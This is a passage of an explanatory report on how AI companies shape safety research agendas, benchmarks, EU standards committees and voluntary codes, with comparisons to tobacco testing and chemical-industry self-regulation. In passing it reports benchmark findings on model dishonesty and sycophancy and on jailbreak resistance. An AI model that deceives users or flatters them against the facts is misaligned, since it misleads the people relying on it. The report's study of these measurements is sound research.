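Agenda bias is harder to measure, because nobody knows what a field would have studied without company money. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and three colleagues use universities as a stand-in for a field without that money. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then used an OpenAI language model to pick out the matching papers that were about safety and reliability. That left 1,178, which a language model sorted into eight categories. For most comparisons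 they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so one with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Comparing their tables shows that the row for "all" generative AI papers in the table of totals leaves out the safety papers. Safety therefore makes up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', not the 20% and 14% found by treating that row as the total.

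The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and testing. Strauss and colleagues describe both as mainly "pre-deployment", meaning before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities.

The team also searched all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety, for words linked to eight high-stakes areas of use. These areas appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The percentages in the table are each area's share of each group's generative AI papers.

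| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

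Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Without them, the companies are slightly ahead, at about 3.5% against 3.2%. Companies also studied accuracy twice as often as universities, relative to their output, probably because customers dislike products that give false information.

The team blames commercial incentives and a belief in extreme risks from the model itself. Commercial incentives are a plausible cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges" that discourage users from sharing bad content, which directs attention to users and away from platform design. But expertise could explain the gap in medicine just as well, since several of the universities have medical schools and none of the companies is a hospital.

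Expertise is a weaker explanation for the shortage of company research on persuasion and addiction, because companies hold the records of how people use their models and are best placed to study these effects. They gave the subject the same small share of their papers as the universities did, though the universities' neglect could be explained by a lack of data. The team found no paper from either group on addiction or on relationships with chatbots.

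The categories also affect the result. The language model could give each paper only one label, and the label for alignment was "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so any paper placed there counted as pre-deployment work. The model put several papers on flattery and persuasion there or in other categories. The team also excluded system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, even though companies discuss risks such as persuasion in them. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, and many of the others may simply describe useful tools for doctors or banks.

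The gap between 4% and 6% is therefore poor evidence that companies avoid research that might hurt them. The companies probably do concentrate on alignment and testing, but they need both to make a product that works, so this is weak evidence about their motives. A better test would use newer papers and compare companies with different business models. If commercial interest matters, companies that earn most of their money from advertising should publish less about persuasion than companies that earn it from subscriptions.

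### The dispute over safety benchmarks

Researchers and companies can also shift the agenda by deciding what counts as safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety instead measure how capable a model is. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

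| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
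| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher score on the ETHICS benchmark as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and say it can happen without any intent to mislead. Researchers who want a safety grant have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work, and readers tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety measure. The test's makers had included that part only to check reading comprehension, and its correlation with capability was 0.77.

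A benchmark can still be useful despite a high correlation. If larger models do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve. This advice is sensible if the trend continues. Their correlations came from models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the individual figures are now mostly of historical interest.

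Later work supports the general worry and suggests that measurement is harder than it seemed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined. If funders reward good scores, researchers have little reason to look for other risks.

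Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a standard test of general knowledge, but their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. So whether R-Judge looks like a test of capability can depend on which score is used. Its headline score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

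Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and another benchmark with only seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Anyone who wanted to argue that one kind of safety comes at the expense of another could find a real small study to cite, much like the propagandist in the simulations.

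None of these studies tests whether company funding affects which benchmarks people use. An investigator could test this by comparing the benchmarks a company reports with those it leaves out. Suppose 20 of 40 available safety benchmarks track capability closely, and a company reports 12 of the 40. If nine of its 12 track capability, choosing 12 at random would produce nine or more about 4% of the time. That would be reason to ask the company how it chose its benchmarks, though it may just prefer popular ones.

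### Farrell's studies of climate organisations

Think tanks and campaign groups write few scientific papers but a great deal of other text. Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, used that text to study organisations that disputed the case for action on climate change. His data, outlined in *Climate Change Politics and Machine Learning*, covered 164 organisations and 4,556 people connected with them. He used US tax records to identify which organisations had taken money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations between 1993 and 2013.

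*Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015) treats the organisations and people as a network, in which an organisation is central if it has many links or connects others that would otherwise be far apart. Organisations funded by either source tended to be central. *America Has a Hidden Climate Denial Network* quotes Farrell's view that the two funders were "reliable indicators of a much larger effort" by companies. ExxonMobil replied that it supported the Stanford climate and energy project. That shows the company also funded other things, but it doesn't explain the pattern Farrell found.

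His companion paper, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), looked at what the organisations wrote. According to a World Economic Forum (2015) article, he collected 40,785 texts, including press releases, blog posts and conference transcripts. Software for this kind of work finds groups of words that often occur together, treats each group as a theme, and estimates how much of each text belongs to each theme. The researcher can then plot a theme's share year by year for funded and unfunded organisations. Two of the themes that grew among funded organisations were the claims that climate change is a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is good for the planet.

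These results show that money, central positions and certain themes went together, but not which came first. ExxonMobil may have chosen organisations that were already well connected and already writing about natural cycles, which would be industrial selection. An organisation with money from another oil company would have counted as unfunded, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they were. Because every organisation belonged to the same movement, the comparison doesn't show how they differed from think tanks that accepted the science.

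### Repeating the studies for AI think tanks

A researcher repeating Farrell's work on AI policy should start with every think tank that publishes regularly on the subject, whatever its views. They should then find the date of each grant, because without it they can't tell whether the money changed what a think tank wrote or went to one that already held those views. Many of the dates are in funders' databases and tax returns, although some are published late. A think tank may also adjust its writing while it is applying, so the application date is better than the payment date if anyone will disclose it.

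Think tanks sometimes remove old pages, so the texts should come from web archives as well as current websites. The investigator should choose the themes before looking at any results. For AI, they might include voluntary evaluations, licensing, legal liability and competition with China. People who can't see the think tanks' names should then check how the software classified a sample of the texts. The investigator should also compare each funded think tank with an unfunded one of similar size that was writing about similar things before the grant.

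In the following invented example, the figures are the share of each group's texts that recommend voluntary evaluations.

| Year | Funded think tanks | Unfunded think tanks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the grant | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| One year before | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
| One year after | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
| Two years after | 22% | 15% | 7 points |

The gap was already widening by 2 points a year before the grants, and it kept widening at the same rate afterwards. The grants therefore seem to have gone to think tanks that were already moving in that direction. With only one year's data from before the grants, the investigator would have missed the earlier trend, and the rise in the average gap from 2 points before the grants to 6 points afterwards would have looked like influence.

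The grants may still have mattered. A think tank that hires five more writers can publish twice as much without changing its views, so the investigator should count texts as well as themes. Farrell also asked which organisations' texts had the most influence on the media and politics. For AI, one could search for distinctive phrases and record where each appeared first. If a phrase appears on a company's blog in March, in a think tank's report in May and in a senator's speech in June, it may have spread from the company to the senator through the think tank, or all three may have taken it from a newspaper in February.

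### Staff moves as evidence

People carry ideas and loyalties between organisations, and job changes are easy to date. Staff pages and CVs show who moved, when and into what role, but rarely whether the person kept shares in a former employer, which may matter more than the old job.

Chance alone produces many staff links between organisations. If 200 people work in a field with 30 organisations, and each has worked at three of them chosen at random, any two organisations have about a 75% chance of sharing at least one current or former employee. A diagram of the field would look like a conspiracy even though nobody had planned anything. It is more useful to check whether two organisations share many more people than expected for their sizes, or whether people move mostly in one direction, such as from companies into the offices that regulate them.

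Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. These moves make universities a less independent comparison group, but they also let an investigator compare the same people's work in both places. Suppose 40 researchers leave universities for AI companies, and papers on the risks of deployed models fall from 12% of their output to 6%. Among similar colleagues who stayed, the share falls from 12% to 10%. The movers' share has fallen 4 percentage points more than their colleagues' share. If each person wrote only five papers before and five after, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the study would need several hundred movers.

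Researchers who move to a company may also have wanted to change subject anyway, and the company may not let them publish all their work. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggested it may have held back papers for competitive reasons. A researcher who joins such a company might keep studying the same risks without publishing on them. The investigator should therefore check how much these researchers still publish before drawing conclusions from their choice of topics, and interview some who have since left the company.

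## Judging industry forums and standards committees

Industry forums and standards committees usually work by consensus and often in private, and an investigator may have no study to check against its funding. The investigator can still compare the final text with earlier drafts, with what companies asked for, and with the results of measuring the same thing another way. Cigarette testing shows why this matters, because a machine test can follow a standard perfectly and still mislead smokers.

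### The cigarette test

For decades, the tar figures on cigarette packets came from smoking machines. In the method set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, the machine takes a 35 ml puff every 60 seconds. The method leaves open the tiny vents that manufacturers put in the paper around the filter, so fresh air dilutes the smoke.

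People don't smoke like this. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) explains that smokers of ventilated cigarettes make up for the dilution by taking in more smoke, smoking more cigarettes, or covering the vents with fingers or lips. Health authorities in Massachusetts and Canada wrote more demanding methods, whose settings come from *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior* (Hensel and Robinson, 2022).

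| Method | Puff | Interval | Vents | Volume per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 35 ml | 60 seconds | Open | 35 ml |
| Massachusetts | 45 ml | 30 seconds | Half blocked | 90 ml |
| Health Canada | 55 ml | 30 seconds | Blocked | 110 ml |

The Canadian machine draws about three times as much per minute as the ISO machine. If half of each ISO puff is fresh air from the vents, the ISO machine pulls only 17.5 ml a minute through the burning tobacco, less than a sixth of the Canadian figure. The difference in measured tar is smaller because heavier puffing burns up the cigarette sooner.

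Hensel and Robinson had records of 8,250 puffs taken by 26 smokers in daily life. The average puff was 55 ml, the same as the Canadian machine's, but individual puffs varied so much that Hensel and Robinson consider none of the three methods realistic.

Tobacco companies played a large part in shaping the ISO method. ISO's tobacco committee based its standards on the methods of CORESTA, a research organisation that the industry's chemists had formed in 1955. In 1993 a Philip Morris employee estimated that about 80% of the committee came from the industry, and advised colleagues to do the technical work in CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it. Only seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting said they represented a national standards body.

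The tobacco industry argues that it did not invent the test. In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, published by a tobacco research institute, Baker (2014) points out that a US government agency, the Federal Trade Commission, specified the first such standard in 1966, three years before CORESTA published a similar one. Baker adds that the test was always meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, and that nobody expected the figures to predict what a smoker would inhale.

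The history is useful because it shows that a public agency can also write a misleading test. The argument that the ISO test worked for comparing cigarettes is weaker. Winnall and colleagues tested 24 varieties of Australian cigarettes with the vents open, as in the ISO test, and again with them blocked. More ventilated cigarettes gave less tar when the vents were open, but with the vents blocked, ventilation no longer predicted tar and yields were far higher. (They report tar as 268% higher, though they may mean 268% of the ISO figure.) So the ISO test was a poor guide even for comparing a "light" cigarette with a strong one.

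Companies could also design a cigarette around the test. British American Tobacco marketed a brand called Barclay as having 1 mg of tar, but smokers' lips tend to block the air channels in its filter, and with the channels blocked it gave 5 mg. Philip Morris objected, so competitors on a committee can sometimes act as a check on each other. In 1989 the two companies settled the dispute by agreeing that CORESTA would develop a new test method for such filters.

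The choice of method for measuring tar could even help a cigarette meet a legal limit. While the European Community was preparing to cap tar at 15 mg, Philip Morris worked to replace national methods with a single one. A manager wrote in 1993 that Marlboro had measured about 15.5 mg under the old method and 14.5 mg under the new one, with no change to the cigarette.

CORESTA still supplies ISO with methods. Tobacco Reporter's *Apples to apples* (2019) describes how CORESTA proposed the first ISO standard for producing e-cigarette vapour in tests, with its own method as the starting point. A British American Tobacco scientist led the project. ISO lists CORESTA as a partner of its tobacco committee, alongside the European Commission. The World Health Organization instead asked a network of laboratories, TobLabNet, to develop its own methods, according to *Comparison of WHO SOPs, CORESTA CRMs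 and ISO Standards* (2017), a conference poster by tobacco company scientists.

### Five questions to ask of a standard

| Question | Where to look | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first draft? | Older documents on the subject, editors' names | Treating shared wording as copying when both texts follow the same law |
| Who can afford to attend? | Fees, travel costs, attendance records | Counting members who never turn up |
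| Who votes? | Rules of procedure | Assuming that everyone who speaks can vote |
| What does it leave unmeasured? | The harm or law that the standard should address | Blaming the committee for a gap in the law |
| Do products already pass? | Test results and company policies from before the standard | Dismissing an easy standard that still forces the worst companies to improve |

### The committee for the AI Act

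The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, but leaves many details open. For example, it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't define how much risk that is. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are working out the details through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission approves one of the committee's standards, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For most high-risk systems, the company checks its own compliance.

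*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, is the most detailed attempt to identify the members of JTC 21. The committee publishes no member list, so the observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched mainly on LinkedIn and found 143 people.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
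| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The observatory's 55% figure includes both companies and consultancies. It counted consultancies because companies may hire them to represent their interests, and consultants don't have to name their clients publicly. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, but more than half of the company representatives worked for European firms.

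The committee has more than 200 registered experts, so the list is incomplete. If the committee had exactly 200, the 78 listed people from companies and consultancies would make up 39% of it. That share would rise to about 68% if the 57 people missing from the list all came from companies and consultancies too. The observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants have an obvious reason to mention it on LinkedIn.

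The European Commission has given two different answers about whether industry holds a majority on the committee. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, though it had no official figures. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

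Both answers could be correct. Membership may have changed, or the consultants may have been classified differently. If all 24 consultants on the observatory's list called themselves independent, industry would make up only 38% of the same 143 people. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check the categories or how many members replied.

A headcount is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told the observatory that about twenty people followed its work and at most five did the writing. A company with one of 50 seats has 2% of the members, but it may produce a fifth of the text if its employee is one of five writers.

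National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations. They have to present the position their national committee has agreed on, so they can't simply vote as Microsoft would like, but they can influence the discussion that produces that position. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions who turned out to have the same manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case: an expert from one country defended a comment by a colleague at the same company in another country.

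Four EU-funded organisations represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses, but they have no vote. The workers' organisation, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI. Another participant, from a nonprofit, said that just getting access to documents had taken nine months. The four organisations do have some influence, as the one for small businesses runs the working group on risk and quality management.

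The standard on quality management is the best test of company influence so far, because a ready-made text existed. This was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. An expert who sat on both committees said that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. The text treated risk as risk to the organisation, which might have let a company balance people's rights against its own profit. A company that already followed it would presumably have had little left to change.

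The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard that kept the parts that fitted European law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the new standard as the first published to support the Act. The standard became applicable in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Drafting the ISO standard was therefore not enough to get the companies the text they wanted, at least when a public authority was prepared to reject it.

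European standards bodies have adopted other international texts more easily. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that most of the 11 AI documents CEN and CENELEC had published by then came from ISO and its sister organisation IEC. Several only define terms or describe concepts, so counting them all would exaggerate what companies gained.

EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so complying with it doesn't show that the company's product treats people fairly. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could follow every step for reducing bias in its data and still cause harm. The committee isn't responsible for all of this gap, because the Act itself requires a quality management system. The standards on data and bias will be a better test of the committee, especially if they set a limit on bias.

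Delaying a standard can help companies as much as weakening its wording. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management for more than a year. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the obligations for high-risk systems through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites late standards as one reason the rules had become a heavier burden than expected. Some of the observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling on purpose. They may be right, but a committee of hundreds of experts working on a new subject would probably have been slow anyway.

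The attempt to catch up caused problems too, because it favoured people who were already taking part. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the committee could skip the final vote, and any comments from the consultation would be held for the next version of the standard.

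In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the committee's secrecy. The Commission replied that it did not know the experts' affiliations. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission also argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would keep AI providers off the committee. This is a good objection to applying those rules, but publishing each member's employer and clients would not exclude anyone.

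In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that standards go through a meaningful review before approval, but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. An earlier letter from the Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, explains what outsiders can expect to see. The EU's highest court has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but has not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. An investigator can therefore compare EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, but can't see who argued for each change.

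### The EU code of practice

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU used a code of practice instead of a standard. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its lead drafters came from outside the companies and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and several academics.

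Model providers had better access than most participants, including dedicated workshops with the chairs that the others did not attend. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated this access in *Coded for Privileged Access*. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their conclusion that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on. That conclusion is about access, and showing what the companies gained from it requires comparing drafts.

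The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks they might consider. Under the final code, published that July, every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

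This brought the code closer to the companies' own safety frameworks, most of which have no trigger for discrimination. But the drafters may have had a legal reason, since the Act ties systemic risk to the most capable models, and weak models can discriminate too. They also kept manipulation in the code, though it is not one of the dangers the companies' frameworks have in common. Meta refused to sign the final code, so the code evidently contained something that at least one large company did not want.

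An investigator could list every change that companies and civil society groups requested and check which ones the next draft adopted. Counting requests that both sides made can make the two sides look more equally successful than they were. Suppose each side asks for 50 changes, and the drafters adopt 30 of the companies' requests (60%) and 15 of the civil society groups' (30%). If 12 of the adopted requests were on both lists, then without those 12 the companies got 18 of 38 (47%) and the civil society groups got 3 of 38 (8%).

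Some requests matter more than others, and a company may ask for more than it expects to get, which lowers its success rate without reducing its influence. Someone who doesn't know who made each request should therefore rate how much that request would change the code. Requests that companies made only in the workshops may have left no public record.

The investigator should also check the code against the law, because comparing drafts alone would miss a subject that every draft handled badly. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) describes an inquiry into possible gaps between the Commission's guidelines on the Act and the code. The inquiry also raised concerns about reporting energy use. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) suggests that energy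 reporting was still weak in October.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

Industry forums have no formal power to write law, but they can supply the first draft of one.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, in 2023 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, in 2016 |
| Money | Members' fees | Companies and philanthropic donors |
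| Governance | A board of company representatives | A board that includes people from companies and nonprofits |
| Main subjects | Severe risks to public safety and security | The effects of AI on society |
| Outside its reach | Discrimination, copyright, compensation for harm | Enforcing its advice |

The Frontier Model Forum is governed by its members, so it is unlikely to publish much that they dislike. The best candidate for an exception is an agreement they announced in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models, since it requires them to admit weaknesses to competitors. But they all have an interest in preventing a disaster that would discredit the whole industry, and the public doesn't see what they exchange.

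The forum's AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million from four member companies and several philanthropists. That is less than a third of the grant that Redwood Research received from Coefficient Giving. The fund began by supporting evaluations of dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies' voluntary frameworks depend on this work. A grantee may still produce an evaluation that embarrasses a funder, so the choice of subject suggests possible agenda bias more than outcome bias. An investigator should find out who selects the grantees, whether the companies see results before publication, and whether the fund has ever paid for work on a question its members would rather avoid, such as legal liability for a failed safeguard.

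The forum also publishes technical reports on evaluations and safety frameworks. These could become influential in the same way as CORESTA's methods, by being ready when a regulator or standards body needs a text. One way to judge how demanding the reports are is to count the recommendations that most members already followed. Suppose the forum makes 40 recommendations and most members already followed 34 of them. Only six (15%) would then require most members to change. If 20 of 40 comparable recommendations from a body without company members would require the same companies to change, that would suggest the forum mostly writes down existing practice. Its reports could still help a new company that doesn't know where to start.

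The Partnership on AI has produced work that is less convenient for its members. In a 2019 report, it criticised the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, though this did the founders little harm because other companies sold the best-known tools. In 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms that includes incidents involving its founders' own products, which few companies would choose to keep about themselves.

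The partnership could not make its members act on any of this, however. Access Now left in 2020 over this lack of influence, and the Chinese company Baidu left the same year. Departures are hard to interpret because an organisation may leave over principle, cost or politics, but Access Now's complaint is specific enough to test by checking whether member companies adopted one of the partnership's recommendations sooner than similar companies outside it. Members that did so may have joined because they already agreed with the recommendation, so their practice before joining matters too.

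### Why committees need company experts

Much of the knowledge needed to write a good technical standard is inside companies. Baker notes that small differences between national smoking-machine methods changed the measured tar by about 10%. A legal limit is hard to enforce if the result depends that much on the laboratory. CORESTA's comparisons between laboratories helped to produce a common method. In AI, too, company engineers know what records a system keeps, which tests give repeatable results, and which requirements would be impossible to follow.

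The Commission makes a similar case for JTC 21. Companies are the main users of its standards, and a rule they can't understand won't protect anyone. The Commission's checklist for standards asks for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. People who have built and tested AI systems are well placed to write both. Companies also have different interests, as the dispute over Barclay showed, so a committee with many small companies may resist a draft that suits only the largest ones.

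Companies can contribute technical knowledge to a standard without deciding what counts as safe enough. A tobacco chemist could explain how to measure tar, but knowing chemistry was not enough to decide whether the measurement should be printed on packets or limited by law. An AI engineer can likewise explain how to measure the rates at which a hiring system rejects equally qualified men and women. But the engineer has no special expertise in how large a difference the law should tolerate, and the engineer's employer has an interest in the answer.

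## Checking voluntary commitments against conduct

A company's reputation can improve on the day it makes a promise, but outsiders may need years to find out whether the company kept it. The tobacco companies' "Frank Statement" of 1954 was so general that nobody could have checked compliance from year to year. The chemical industry's voluntary code is easier to check because it covers pollution, which American plants have to report to the government.

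### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry lost public trust. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its main American trade association launched a code called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. They were supposed to keep reducing waste, for example, but could comply by using less office paper.

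In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with the plant's actual emissions.

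Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they found no sign of a benefit but did not firmly establish harm. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the association could easily have credited the code. But members cut emissions no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began cutting them faster.

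Companies chose whether to join, and dirtier ones joined more often, so simply comparing members with non-members is unreliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that made a company more likely to join but shouldn't have affected pollution at a particular plant. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey persuades Dow to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase offset nearly four years of decline.

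That figure is less certain than it looks. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by the same two economists, studied fewer plants and found no statistically clear difference on average. The claim that the code failed to reduce pollution is much safer than the claim that it raised pollution by a particular amount.

### Why members could do worse

Membership may have worked like insurance, because after an accident or a lawsuit a member could cite the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. The code also made good and bad companies look alike, so campaigners and regulators had less reason to single out the worst. Under less pressure, a company could spend less on pollution control. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

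Other explanations are less damning. King and Lenox point out that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

The code seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69%. Another method gave a smaller benefit of 0.66 accidents, or about 15% from the same starting point. A company has more reason to keep a promise about explosions than one about routine emissions, because an explosion damages its own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. An investigator should therefore score each promise in a code separately.

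King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. A government regulator backed the nuclear programme and could inspect a plant and order it to shut down. King and Lenox concluded that a code probably needs penalties, and outsiders who know enough to judge performance to administer them.

### What outside certification changed

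The chemical association did tighten the code. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

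*Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Certification may have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect. But a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without checking its emissions, and the European quality management standard for AI has the same limitation.

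### Scoring a promise

The chemical studies used a measure of conduct that the companies hadn't designed for that purpose. AI companies' promises rarely come with such a measure, so the investigator has to build one.

1. Split the promise into acts that a stranger could check with a yes or no. "We will share evaluation results" could become "the company publishes test results for each new model".
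2. Give each act a date. Test results that appear two months after a model's release may satisfy a promise to publish, but they come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch.
3. Collect evidence from the company and from outsiders, and save dated copies.
4. Have two people score every act separately, and record how often they agree before they discuss anything. "No evidence" needs its own category, because a company may have kept a promise in private.
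5. Apply the same rules to companies that didn't sign, and to what every company did before the signing date.

The last step takes the most work, and it can reverse the conclusion. In this invented example, the figures are average scores out of 100.

| | Before signing | After signing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Companies that didn't | 35 | 52 | +17 |

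The signatories improved by 15 points and the others improved by 17 without promising anything, so signing is associated with a change of −2 points (15 − 17). The signatories could still truthfully announce a 15-point improvement.

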